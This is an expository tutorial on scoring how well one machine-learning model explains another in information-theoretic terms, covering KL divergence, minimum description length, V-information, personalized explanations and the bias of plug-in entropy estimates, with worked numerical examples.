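# How well one model explains another, measured in bits, and interpretation as minimum description length

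## What does it mean to measure an explanation in bits?

An explanation of a machine-learning model is often a second, simpler model, such as a rule in plain words, a short program, a circuit (a small part of a neural network that does a particular job), or a smaller network that imitates the original. A good explanation is short and predicts most of what the original model does. Information theory, the mathematics of how short messages can be, lets us measure both properties as lengths in bits. We can then add the two lengths to check whether an extra detail improves the explanation's predictions enough to justify the added length.

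Suppose someone explains a large neural network that sorts pictures of handwritten digits into the classes 0 to 9 with one rule: "If the ink encloses a loop, guess 0, 6, 8 or 9; if not, guess 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 7." Both the rule and the assumption that the network never breaks it are invented for the sake of the arithmetic. How much of the network's behaviour does the rule leave unexplained, and how many bits does it take to state the rule?

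Without a rule, specifying one of ten equally likely answers takes log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits per picture. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) applies this calculation to the labels of MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 digit pictures, and gets 199,000 bits. A list of the network's answers takes the same number of bits if the sender knows nothing about them. The rule cuts the candidates to four for a picture with a loop (2 bits) and to six for a picture without one (2.58 bits). If four pictures in ten have a loop, the average falls to 2.35 bits per picture and the whole list to about 141,000. The rule therefore accounts for about 58,000 bits and leaves 141,000 unexplained.

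Stating the rule takes about 80 characters, or roughly 650 bits at eight bits a character. The message can be this short only if the recipient already knows what a loop is.

M is the target model, E is the explaining model, and D is the input distribution, meaning the probability of each input x. M(y|x) is the probability that M gives output y on input x, and E(y|x) is the probability that E assigns to that output. In the digit case, E(y|x) is 1/4 for each of 0, 6, 8 and 9 when x contains a loop. E has to predict M's output even when that output is wrong, so if the network takes a sloppy 7 for a 1, a perfect explanation predicts 1. The result also depends on D, so if none of the pictures contained a loop, the same rule would leave 2.58 bits per picture instead of 2.35.

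### Why a probability is a length

The surprisal of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p bits. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, a given face of a fair die has 2.58 bits, and an outcome that is sure to happen has 0. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, preferred a logarithm partly because it matches the intuition that two punched cards hold twice as much information as one, even though the number of possible messages is squared. Shannon credits the word "bit" to J. W. Tukey.

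Surprisal is also a literal length. Suppose a sender encodes each outcome as a codeword of 0s and 1s and transmits the codewords with no separators. The receiver can still split the string correctly if no codeword is the beginning of another. Such a code is called a prefix code. In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) give the example of four symbols 1, 2, 3 and 4 with codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. The message 1421 becomes 0111100, which can be decoded in only one way.

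Each codeword uses up a share of the available strings. One long binary string in eight begins with 110, and no other codeword may begin that way, so a three-bit codeword takes an eighth of the supply. A codeword of length l takes 2^(−l), and the shares cannot add up to more than 1:

Σ 2^(−l(x)) ≤ 1

This is the Kraft inequality. Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies it, there is a prefix code with those lengths. Shares that add up to 1 form a probability distribution, so every distribution has a matching code, in which an outcome of probability 1/8 gets a 3-bit codeword and an outcome of probability 1/2 gets a 1-bit codeword.

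Code lengths can be fractions, such as 2.58 bits for one roll of a die, even though a sender can only transmit whole binary digits. Encoding a long run of rolls as a single message loses at most one bit to rounding over the entire run, so researchers ignore rounding.

### Average lengths

Entropy is the average surprisal of an outcome under its own distribution P:

H(P) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die has 2.58 bits. A coin that lands heads one time in five has 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.72 bits. By Shannon's noiseless coding theorem, the best prefix code for P uses on average between H(P) and H(P) + 1 bits per outcome, so entropy is the shortest achievable average length to within one bit.

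Reaching it requires knowing P. Suppose the sender believes in some other distribution Q and builds the code for that. The average cost is then the cross-entropy,

H(P, Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/q(x)),

and the excess over H(P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)) = H(P, Q) − H(P)

*A Short Introduction to Model Selection, Kolmogorov Complexity and Minimum Description Length* (Nannen, 2010) describes KL divergence as what happens when one encodes with the wrong probabilities. A sender who takes the one-in-five coin for a fair one uses 1 bit per toss instead of the 0.72 needed, an excess of 0.28. A sender who encodes a fair coin with the one-in-five code uses 1.32 bits per toss instead of 1, an excess of 0.32. KL divergence therefore depends on which distribution is the true one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical.

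The number of bits can also be infinite. If Q gives probability zero to something that does happen, no codeword exists for that outcome. If an explanation claims that something "always" happens, a single counterexample in a million cases makes the number of bits infinite. A usable E either gives some probability to every outcome that might occur or includes a list of exceptions.

Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy in training. Blier and Ollivier note that this loss is exactly the code length of the labels for a receiver who has the inputs and the model.

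Two more averages concern pairs of variables. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after one learns X, and mutual information is the reduction:

H(Y|X) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ (1/p(y|x))

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Let Y be the result of rolling a fair die and X the answer to "is it even?". Y has 2.58 bits of entropy before the answer is known and 1.58 bits afterwards, when three faces remain, so the mutual information is 1 bit. It is the same in both directions, because parity has 1 bit of entropy and knowing the face removes all of it. Mutual information is also the KL divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent, so it is zero exactly when they are independent. In the digit case, knowing whether there is a loop reduces the entropy of the network's answer from 3.32 to 2.35 bits, so the mutual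 information is 0.97 bits. No method that uses the loop alone can save more than this on average.

Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a single observation may increase uncertainty even though observations reduce it on average. For example, a machine might have a warning lamp that lights on one day in ten. When the lamp is off, the machine certainly works, and when it is lit, the machine fails half the time. Someone who ignores the lamp has 0.29 bits of uncertainty about whether the machine will work, and someone who sees it lit has a full bit. The lamp still provides 0.19 bits of information on average, because it removes all uncertainty on the days it is off. An explanation can likewise score well on average over D and be of no use on the inputs that matter most.

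Mutual information also doesn't measure how hard information is to extract. Processing X can never increase its mutual information with Y (the data processing inequality), and any reversible scrambling of X leaves it unchanged, so an encrypted message counts as just as informative as its plain text.

### The length of a single object

Entropy belongs to a random source. A source that sends one of two fixed messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, even if each message is a long novel. But an explanation is a single object, and nobody knows a distribution from which it was drawn. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently proposed a measure for single objects in the 1960s. Choose a universal computer U, and consider every program p that makes U print a given string x and then halt. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the number of bits in the shortest of these programs:

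K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

The conditional form K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x given y as input. If y is x written backwards, K(x|y) is only the few bits needed for a reversing routine, no matter how complicated x is.

Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 2,500 times, and a one-line loop prints it. The second records tosses of a fair coin. Almost certainly, no program for it is much shorter than one that quotes it in full, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. The third string has about four times as many 0s as 1s and otherwise no pattern. It can be compressed to about 7,200 bits, because a coin that lands on 1 a fifth of the time has an entropy of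 0.72 bits per toss. More generally, when a simple computable distribution generates strings, their average Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that prints a string) is close to the distribution's entropy. The two differ by at most the complexity of the distribution itself plus a constant.

No program can compute K for every string. Vitányi (2020) gives a short proof in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*. Suppose such a program existed. A search routine could then use it to find and print the first string with a complexity of at least a million bits. The routine would be short, since one million takes only about 20 bits to write, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print.

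One can approximate K(x) from above by running every program up to a certain length for longer and longer, and keeping the shortest one that has printed x so far. The estimate eventually falls to K(x), but no general procedure can determine when it has done so or how far above K(x) it still is. So any reported length for a shortest description is an upper bound, and failing to find a short description of a network does not prove that none exists.

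K also depends on the programming language, though only up to a point. By the invariance theorem, for any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The proof uses a translator between languages. Adding a Java-to-LISP translator to the front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x that is longer by the size of the translator. The same works in reverse, and neither translator depends on x. Vitányi adds that the reference machines must be "optimal", a condition that popular accounts leave out and that not every universal machine meets. For example, a machine that accepts only programs written twice in a row is still universal, but it doubles every complexity.

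The constant matters little when x is very long, but it can badly distort the result when x is short. Grünwald warns that the theorem has little force for small samples, where the choice of hypothesis may depend on details of syntax. The loop rule, for example, takes 650 bits in English. In a language with no word for "loop", it also needs a loop-detecting routine, which might take several thousand bits. That difference is tolerable next to the 58,000 bits the rule saves, but it could decide which of two rival one-line rules counts as simpler.

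### The two-part code

Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, turned description length into a method for choosing between statistical models. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, sum up the minimum description length (MDL) principle as the view that the shortest description of the data provides the best explanation of it. In its oldest form the description is a two-part code, which sends a hypothesis and then the data with the hypothesis's help:

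L(data) = L(hypothesis) + L(data | hypothesis)

The second term is the surprisal of the data under the hypothesis. When the data are M's outputs and the hypothesis is E, the two terms answer the two questions about the loop rule: L(E) is what the rule costs to state, and the other term is what it leaves unexplained. (Some researchers go further and treat the network itself, weights and all, as the thing to describe.)

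To see the trade-off, suppose M gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers to inputs in a fixed order, 250 of them yes. The answers repeat the pattern no, no, no, yes, except in ten places. A description of a repeating pattern gives its period k, then its k answers. Grünwald's simple code for whole numbers needs 2 log₂ k + 1 bits for the period, so this pattern takes 5 + 4 = 9 bits. Correcting it takes 10 bits for the number of exceptions and another 78 bits to identify which ten of the 1,000 places they occupy.

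| Hypothesis | L(hypothesis) | L(data given hypothesis) | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: a bare list of answers | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| "No" every time, with 250 exceptions | 2 | 816 | 818 |
| No, no, no, yes, with 10 exceptions | 9 | 88 | 97 |
| The same pattern, plus a special clause for each exception | 309 | 10 | 319 |

The last row assumes that each special clause identifies its input by three features, at 10 bits each. This explanation fits perfectly, but its total is longer because each clause adds 30 bits and removes an exception that takes only about 8. If one 30-bit clause covered all ten exceptions, the total would drop to 49 bits and the extra detail would be worth including. *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Quinlan and Rivest, 1989) applies the principle to decision trees, where each new branch raises the same question of whether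 the added detail saves more bits than it takes to describe.

The choice of code is more arbitrary for the hypothesis than for the data given the hypothesis. Grünwald argues that surprisal is the only reasonable choice of length for the data given the hypothesis. There are many possible codes for the hypothesis itself, and a hypothesis that is short in one can be very long in another. One safeguard is to fix the code before seeing any data. Otherwise, someone who has seen the 1,000 answers can reserve the codeword "1" for that exact list and claim a one-bit explanation. Rissanen and others later developed codes that avoid a separate description of the hypothesis, which removes the arbitrariness for many ordinary statistical models. The variational and online codes now used for neural networks belong to this line of work. However, someone still has to choose a description language for a rule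 in English or a circuit diagram.

Grünwald argues that MDL is a strategy for learning from limited data and does not claim that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. He is replying to a further objection, that preferring short hypotheses must mislead people because the world is complicated. As the data grow, the hypothesis MDL selects may grow too. On this view, "noise" is whatever the current hypothesis fails to compress, and a better hypothesis may compress it. The loop rule leaves 141,000 bits unexplained, and a second line might account for most of them.

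## How many bits of one model's behaviour does another model account for?

The loop rule accounts for 58,000 of the 199,000 bits in the digit network's answers, or 29%. This was easy to calculate because the network gave one fixed answer to each picture, but many models give probabilities instead. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the token it prints is usually drawn at random from those probabilities. Even someone with a perfect copy of the model can't predict the draw, so a fair score for an explanation has to exclude the bits that come from this randomness.

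### Expected KL divergence

The KL divergence from M to E does this, because it counts only the bits that E needs beyond M's own entropy. Averaging over the input distribution D gives the bits per input that E leaves unexplained:

U(E) = Σₓ D(x) Σᵧ M(y|x) log₂ (M(y|x)/E(y|x))

Suppose M answers yes or no to four equally likely inputs, and answers yes with probability 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 respectively. The best prediction that ignores the input is yes with probability 0.6, which is M's average. A simple rule predicts yes with probability 0.9 for the first two inputs and 0.3 for the last two.

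| Input | M says yes | Constant | Bits unexplained | Rule | Bits unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.326 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.326 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.794 | 0.3 | 0.168 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.3 | 0.126 |
| Average | | | 0.369 | | 0.073 |

On the third input, for example, the constant leaves 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.6) + 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.4) = 0.794 bits. The fraction explained compares the two averages:

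fraction explained = 1 − U(E)/U(baseline) = 1 − 0.073/0.369 ≈ 80%

The rule does worse than the constant on the fourth input, which the average doesn't show. An explanation can also do worse than the baseline overall, and then the fraction is negative.

This fraction excludes M's own randomness, which amounts to 0.602 bits per input. If we include it, the total surprisal falls from 0.971 bits with the constant to 0.675 with the rule, a reduction of only 30%. Even a perfect copy of M would reduce it by only 38%. The idea of dividing by the most that could be explained predates neural-network interpretability. Cameron and Windmeijer (1997), in *An R-squared Measure of Goodness of Fit*, used the proportional reduction in KL divergence to extend R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains, to models of yes-or-no outcomes and counts.

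M comes first in the divergence, KL(M‖E), because M produces the outputs. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) uses this direction to test sparse autoencoders as explanations of a network that models the course of diseases. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations (the numbers the network computes at that point) as combinations of a few features. The researchers put the rewritten activations back into the network and measure the KL divergence from the original predictions to the new ones. The opposite direction, KL(E‖M), can be small even when E leaves out rare behaviour. If M gives a dangerous answer one time in a hundred and E assigns that answer zero probability, KL(M‖E) is infinite, but KL(E‖M) is only 0.014 bits.

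A simpler score is the share of inputs on which two models have the same most probable answer. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports both scores for simplified replacements of language models at four sizes, and the smallest replacement agrees with its original on 98.7% of tokens. Agreement is easy to interpret, but it ignores the probabilities. In the four-input example, a rule that predicts 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 agrees with M on every input where M has a likelier answer, yet it leaves 0.381 bits unexplained, more than the constant does.

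### The baseline and the scale

A poor baseline makes any explanation look good. Interpretability researchers often compare an explanation with a damaged network, as in the formula that *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses:

CE recovered = (CE_zero − CE_recon)/(CE_zero − CE_clean)

CE is the cross-entropy on real text. "Clean" refers to the intact model, "recon" to the model with the autoencoder's version of one layer, and "zero" to the model with that layer's activations set to zero. Zeroing a layer can make a model far worse than a predictor that ignores its input. Suppose the damaged version of the four-input model outputs yes 1% of the time, whatever the input, which leaves 3.39 bits unexplained. The two-group rule then explains 98% of those bits, and the constant 0.6, which uses nothing about the input, explains 89%.

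This formula also compares each network with the text, not with the other network. Suppose the right answer is a fair coin toss, and M predicts heads with probability 0.6 while E predicts heads with probability 0.4. Both have the same cross-entropy on the tosses, so the score is perfect, even though the KL divergence from M to E is 0.117 bits.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) argues that a score needs an upper reference point as well as a lower one. Garg trained small networks to pool the results of several studies, then measured how well a separate predictor could read a statistical quantity from their activations. After a change in the data, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. This drop reflected a loss of information in the data, not a failure of the networks. The upper reference point, which is the best score possible from the full input, fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The lower one, which is the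 score possible from the studies' reported variances alone, rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The networks' score therefore went from 78% to 82% of the distance from the lower point to the upper one. In the four-input example, the constant is the lower reference point and M itself is the upper one, and both change whenever D does.

A low average over D also doesn't guarantee a low figure on any particular kind of input. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares two ways of training autoencoders for GPT-2. On 2,048 new sequences of web text, the new method's KL divergence from the original model was 1 to 3% lower than the standard method's, but the paper notes that this doesn't imply the model's behaviour survives equally well on every task.

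The same KL divergence, in bits, may correspond to very different amounts of lost mechanism in a weak model and a strong one. Common patterns account for much of a language model's success, and further training brings smaller and smaller improvements. A strong model could therefore lose most of its mechanisms and still get ordinary next tokens roughly right with the few that remain. The same damage to a weak model might change its predictions much more.

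In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) show how large this effect can be. They split the weights of a small four-layer language model into simple pieces, about 10,000 of which are in use, and trained the split so that a few pieces at a time would reproduce the model's output, measuring error by KL divergence. When the model used only the pieces their method marks as needed, about 205 per token, its cross-entropy on text was 2.94, against 2.71 for the intact model. If these losses are in nats (1.44 bits each), as is usual, the gap is about a third of a bit per token. But the original model had already reached 2.94 after 11.8% of its training. They note that when an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced a single layer of GPT-4, the loss matched that of GPT-4 after 10% of its training.

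Converting bits into training effort partly answers the doubt, because it shows how hard the missing bits were to learn, but it doesn't count the missing mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues also caution that comparisons between models assume that developers trained both with similar efficiency. KL divergence is still the right measure of how well E predicts M, but both it and the fraction explained are poor measures of how much of M's mechanism E describes.

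### Mutual information between outputs

Another approach measures the mutual information between the two models' answers. If Y_M is M's answer to a random input and Y_E is E's answer to the same input, then I(Y_M; Y_E) is the number of bits that E's answer provides about M's.

Suppose M deterministically outputs yes for half of the inputs and no for the rest, and E always gives the opposite answer. Anyone who sees E's answer knows M's, so the conditional entropy is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible. The KL divergence is infinite, because E assigns probability zero to every answer M gives. Mutual information depends only on how often each pair of answers occurs together, so renaming the answers doesn't change it.

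This can be an advantage when an explanation uses its own vocabulary, but it also hides the length of the dictionary needed to translate that vocabulary. "Reverse every answer" takes one bit. An arbitrary renaming of the ten digits takes log₂ 10!, or about 22 bits, and an arbitrary renaming of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary of Bushnaq and colleagues' model takes about 700,000. A two-part code would include those bits in the length of the explanation, whereas mutual information leaves them out.

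Mutual information also corrects miscalibrated probabilities if we compute it from the probability E states instead of a sampled answer. The two-group rule then has 0.296 bits of mutual information with M's answer, which is exactly the 0.369 − 0.073 bits it saves over the constant. The timid rule also has 0.296 bits, because it separates the inputs into the same two groups. So does a rule that predicts 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, although it leaves 1.586 bits unexplained, more than four times as many as the constant. Mutual information measures how many bits E would save if each probability it states were replaced with M's true average for the inputs given that probability.

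Sampling the answers creates the opposite problem, because even a perfect explanation then scores badly. Two independent draws from M on the same input share only 0.155 bits, since they have the input in common but not the randomness. The score for a sampled copy therefore depends on both how good the explanation is and how random the target is.

The most serious problem with measuring explanations by mutual information is that an E that merely copies the input x gets the highest possible score. By the data processing inequality, an output that E computes from x can't carry more information about M's answer than x does, and a copy of x carries exactly as much.

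If M is deterministic, its answer has zero entropy given the input, because only one answer is possible. An observer can still be uncertain about the answer, either because they don't know which input will arrive, as in the calculation for the digit network, or because they have the input but can't work out the answer. Shannon's measures don't capture the second kind of uncertainty, because they assume unlimited computation.

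Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, show how much a string's entropy can depend on the observer's computing time. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. The string's Shannon entropy is only k bits, because the seed determines the whole string. But they prove that if the generator is cryptographically secure, the entropy is almost n bits for an observer whose computing time can grow only as a polynomial in the string's length.

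### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the observer's limits into the definition. The observer may use only predictors from a chosen family V. A predictor f receives either an input x or a blank ∅, which stands for having no input, and returns a probability for every outcome. f[x](y) is the probability of outcome y given x. Two entropies follow, along with the difference between them:

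H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

H_V(Y|∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](y)]

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Here E[·] is an average over x and y, and "inf" is the lowest value that members of V reach or approach. The first line, the predictive conditional V-entropy, is the average surprisal of the best predictor in V that sees the input. The second, the V-entropy, is the average surprisal of the best predictor in V that doesn't see it. Their difference, the V-information, is the number of bits by which seeing the input reduces average surprisal for an observer who can only use predictors in V.

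V must also satisfy a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If a predictor in V can output a distribution P, V must also contain a predictor that always outputs P, with or without an input, so the observer can always ignore x. Without this condition, an irrelevant input could make predictions worse. Suppose Y and X are two unrelated fair coins, and the only permitted predictor gives heads a probability of 0.99 or 0.01 depending on X, and 0.5 when it sees nothing. Encoding Y then takes 1 bit without X and 3.33 bits on average with X, so X would carry −2.33 bits of V-information about Y. Optional ignorance guarantees that V-information is never negative and that it is zero when X and Y are independent.

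If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. The proof splits the average surprisal into two parts, where P is the true distribution of Y given x:

E[−log₂ f[x](y)] = H(Y|X) + E[KL(P(·|x) ‖ f[x])]

An unrestricted observer can choose f equal to P, which makes the KL term zero and leaves the ordinary conditional entropy. The same equation connects V-information to the measure at the start of this section, because if Y is M's output, then P is M, and H_V(Y|X) is M's entropy plus the expected KL divergence from M to the best explanation in V.

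In the four-input example, let V contain every rule that gives one probability to the first two inputs and one to the last two. The best is the 0.9 and 0.3 rule, which lowers the surprisal from 0.971 to 0.675 bits, so the V-information is 0.296 bits. An unrestricted observer would gain 0.369 bits, so the ratio is again 80%.

#### Why computation can create usable information

An encrypted message X and its decrypted text t(X) have the same mutual information with a fact Y that the text reveals, such as whether the writer is angry. If V contains ordinary methods of analysing language, they get almost no information about Y from X and a good deal from t(X), so I_V(X→Y) is close to zero and I_V(t(X)→Y) is greater. The data processing inequality fails for V-information here because the methods in V can't decrypt X.

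A simpler example doesn't involve cryptography. Suppose M says yes when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time, independently of the other. Suppose also that V contains only rules that look at a single input. Knowing the state of one switch doesn't change the chance of a yes, so the V-information is zero. Adding an indicator that lights up when the switches differ raises it to one bit, even though the switches fully determine the indicator. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an outcome depends on the square of a quantity and no linear model can extract all the information.

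The inequality holds again if V is rich enough. If, for every predictor f in V, V also contains the predictor that first applies the processing step t and then f, the observer can do the processing unaided, and t(X) offers nothing beyond X. "Creating" information in this sense means doing work that the observer couldn't have done, which also fairly describes what many explanations do.

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on videos of two moving digits, where the motion followed deterministic rules. Every pair of frames shares the same amount of Shannon information, so that measure can't be used to recover the order of the frames. With an image-predicting neural network as V, frames close together in time had more V-information about each other, and the method recovered their order at distances of fewer than nine frames. At greater distances the estimates became irregular because the network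 overfitted.

#### Direction

V-information can differ by direction, which is why its notation has an arrow, whereas mutual information is the same both ways. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but recovering them from the product is, as far as anyone knows, very slow on ordinary computers. If V contains everything computable in polynomial time, the primes carry far more V-information about the product than the product carries about the primes.

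The result of comparing two networks can depend on the direction of the comparison. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, analyse "stitching", in which a researcher translates one network's internal activations into a form that the rest of another network can use. They prove that the extra loss from the best available translation is a form of conditional V-information. A good translation from A to B shows that A contains what B needs for the task, but B may still lack what A needs. For example, a layer's input always suffices to produce its output, because the layer itself does the translation, but the layer may discard details that no translation back can restore. They therefore recommend testing both directions. If E is meant to explain M, E has to predict M, and predicting E from M's activations does not show that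 it can.

#### R-squared, and what 40% of a layer tells us

R² is another special case, in which the observer can make only linear predictions. Let V contain bell curves of a fixed width, centred on a linear function of x when the input is available and on a constant when it isn't. Apart from a constant and the choice of units, the surprisal of y is its squared distance from the centre. The V-entropy is then the variance of Y, the conditional V-entropy is the average squared error of the best linear prediction, and the difference between them is R² times the variance.

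Suppose we predict half of the neurons in a layer from the other half and explain 40% of their variance. We learn little from this result alone about what the layer does. Both halves may be responding to the same property of the input, such as the language of a text, without either influencing the other. The unexplained 60% may be noise, or it may contain everything that affects M's output. The percentage also depends on the predictor, and a larger one might reach 55%.

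The figure is more useful for comparing ways to divide a network. If the halves explain 40% of each other under one division and 5% under another, the second division is the better candidate for studying one part at a time. It is only a candidate, because parts that share no information can still work together. For example, the two switches are independent, but neither helps predict M without the other.

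#### Measuring it in practice

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, estimate V-information by training a model twice. One copy learns to predict the labels from the inputs, and the other learns from blank inputs. The estimate is the second copy's average surprisal on new examples minus the first copy's. It depends on how well the training went, because training may not find the best predictor in V. Xu and colleagues bound the error from a limited sample. To apply the method to an explanation problem, one uses M's outputs as the labels.

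The same two copies give a score for every single case:

PVI(x→y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

Here g′ is the copy that receives the input and g is the copy that doesn't. This pointwise V-information averages to the V-information but can be negative for individual cases. When M outputs yes for the fourth input in the example, the score is −1 bit, because the rule gave that answer a probability of 0.3 and the constant gave it 0.6. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring sentences in a collection of grammatical judgements were mislabelled. Very low scores can likewise be used to find the inputs where an explanation's rule is misleading.

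Usable information can also be measured for a single feature. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) does this for sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The full pairs gave 0.969 bits of usable information about the labels, and the words common to both sentences gave 0.289 bits on their own. In a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, a list of offensive words gave 0.563 of the 0.649 bits. A model trained on such tweets might have an equally short explanation, but checking this would require using the model's outputs instead of the human labels.

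### When V is the set of explanations a person can use

V can also be the set of rules that a particular person can apply to an input to predict M's output, since the definition doesn't require neural networks. H_V(Y|X) is then the surprise that remains once the person has been given the best rule in V. Optional ignorance holds because anyone can ignore the input and always give the same forecast.

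This provides a way to measure how hard a model is to understand. A computer with a copy of M's weights may be able to predict M perfectly, while M still has almost no V-information for a person because every rule that predicts it well is too long to follow. An explanation succeeds when it is in V and has a low expected KL divergence from M. One can test whether a rule belongs to V by giving it to people and asking them to predict M's answers to new inputs.

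The result depends mostly on the choice of V, however. If V contains only one-line rules, nearly every network looks inexplicable. If we let the person use a computer, V may contain the network itself, which leaves nothing to explain. V-information also allows every rule in V without penalty and excludes all others, so a rule that takes an afternoon to learn counts the same as one that takes a moment. A series of growing families shows how many more bits each increase in complexity explains, which a single V can't. In the four-input example, rules with one group of inputs leave 0.369 bits unexplained, rules with two groups leave at least 0.073, and rules with three groups leave none.

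A result for one V may not hold for another. Xu and colleagues examined methods that alter data to stop an adversary from recovering a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. On three standard datasets, the methods worked well against the type of network used in training but failed against other types. Similarly, when an explanation leaves nothing more for the observers in V to extract, a more capable observer may still extract a good deal more.

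### What the user already knows

Two people with the same abilities may still need different explanations, because one of them already knows part of the answer. Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, represent a user's prior understanding of a case by a summary u. The summary might be the prediction of a simple model that the user has in mind. The value of an explanation e of M's prediction ŷ is then the conditional mutual information:

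I(e; ŷ|u) = H(ŷ|u) − H(ŷ|u, e)

This is the uncertainty that e removes from what remains after u. The best explanation is the one with the highest value in a set F of permitted explanations, such as lists of at most five features.

Jung and Nardelli work out the case in which the features follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and both the prediction and the summary are weighted sums of features. The value of an explanation is then half the logarithm of the prediction's variance before the explanation divided by its variance after, so an explanation that cuts the variance to a quarter is worth one bit. Finding the best list of features becomes the regression problem of predicting M's output from u and a few other features.

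For instance, suppose M's prediction is 3a + 2b + c, where a, b and c are independent features that each have a variance of 1. To someone who knows nothing about the case, the prediction has a variance of 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. Telling them the value of a reduces the variance to 5 and is worth 0.74 bits, while telling them the value of b instead is worth 0.24 bits. Someone who already knows a gains nothing from hearing it again, but learning b reduces their variance from 5 to 1 and is worth 1.16 bits. The best single feature to mention is therefore a for the first person and b for the second, and b is worth more to the second person because they already know a.

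The measure has the same weaknesses as mutual information. It assumes that users draw every possible conclusion from e, so an encrypted explanation scores as high as a readable one. Stating M's prediction outright would remove all uncertainty about it without explaining anything. The set F has to exclude such cases, just as V has to exclude rules that nobody can follow. A natural repair is to condition V-information on u, which measures how much e improves the predictions of a user with particular abilities and knowledge. Jung and Nardelli don't model the user's ability to draw conclusions, and instead rely on F to keep explanations comprehensible.

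A related approach is to change the model being explained instead of the explanation. *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues, 2020) trains a model to make few errors and to have low conditional entropy H(ŷ|u), so that a given user finds its predictions unsurprising. One example is a hate speech detector for a user who associates hate speech with certain keywords. A model that gives the same answer to everything would be perfectly explainable by this standard, so training has to balance entropy against accuracy. If the user's keywords are a poor guide to hate speech, making the detector more predictable to that user will also make it less accurate.

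## How many samples does it take to estimate these quantities?

Every example so far gave the probabilities. In practice, a researcher usually has to estimate entropies and divergences from a finite sample of inputs and a model's responses to them. The obvious method tends to make explanations look better than they are, and for activations with thousands of dimensions, no feasible sample is large enough without further assumptions. Measuring how well one model predicts another is much easier, because a researcher can run both models as often as needed.

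### Counting frequencies

The simplest method, called the plug-in estimator, is to count how often each outcome occurs, treat the frequencies as probabilities and put them into the formula. Suppose we toss a fair coin twice. Half the time the two tosses match, so the frequencies are 1 and 0 and the estimated entropy is 0 bits. Otherwise the estimate is 1 bit. The average estimate is therefore 0.5 bits, although the coin's entropy is 1 bit. The estimate is too low on average because chance makes a sample look more uneven than its source, and more uneven distributions have lower entropy.

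To find the size of the error, let p be the true probabilities of m outcomes and p̂ their frequencies in N independent samples. Encoding the sample with the code designed for p takes H(p̂) + KL(p̂‖p) per outcome. The frequencies are correct on average, so over many repeated samples this length averages H(p). Rearranging gives

E[H(p̂)] = H(p) − E[KL(p̂‖p)]

In *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, Paninski (2003) uses this identity to show that the plug-in estimate of entropy is too low on average for every source with more than one possible outcome.

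When N is much larger than m, the frequencies are close to the probabilities, and the KL divergence in nats (1.44 bits each) is approximately half the sum of (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ. The average of (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N, so each outcome adds (1 − pᵢ)/N to the sum, and all m of them add (m − 1)/N. The bias is therefore

bias of H ≈ −(m − 1)/(2N) nats

The usual correction adds (m̂ − 1)/(2N) to the entropy estimate, where N is the number of samples and m̂ is the number of different outcomes among them. This is the Miller–Madow formula from 1955, which *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives step by step.

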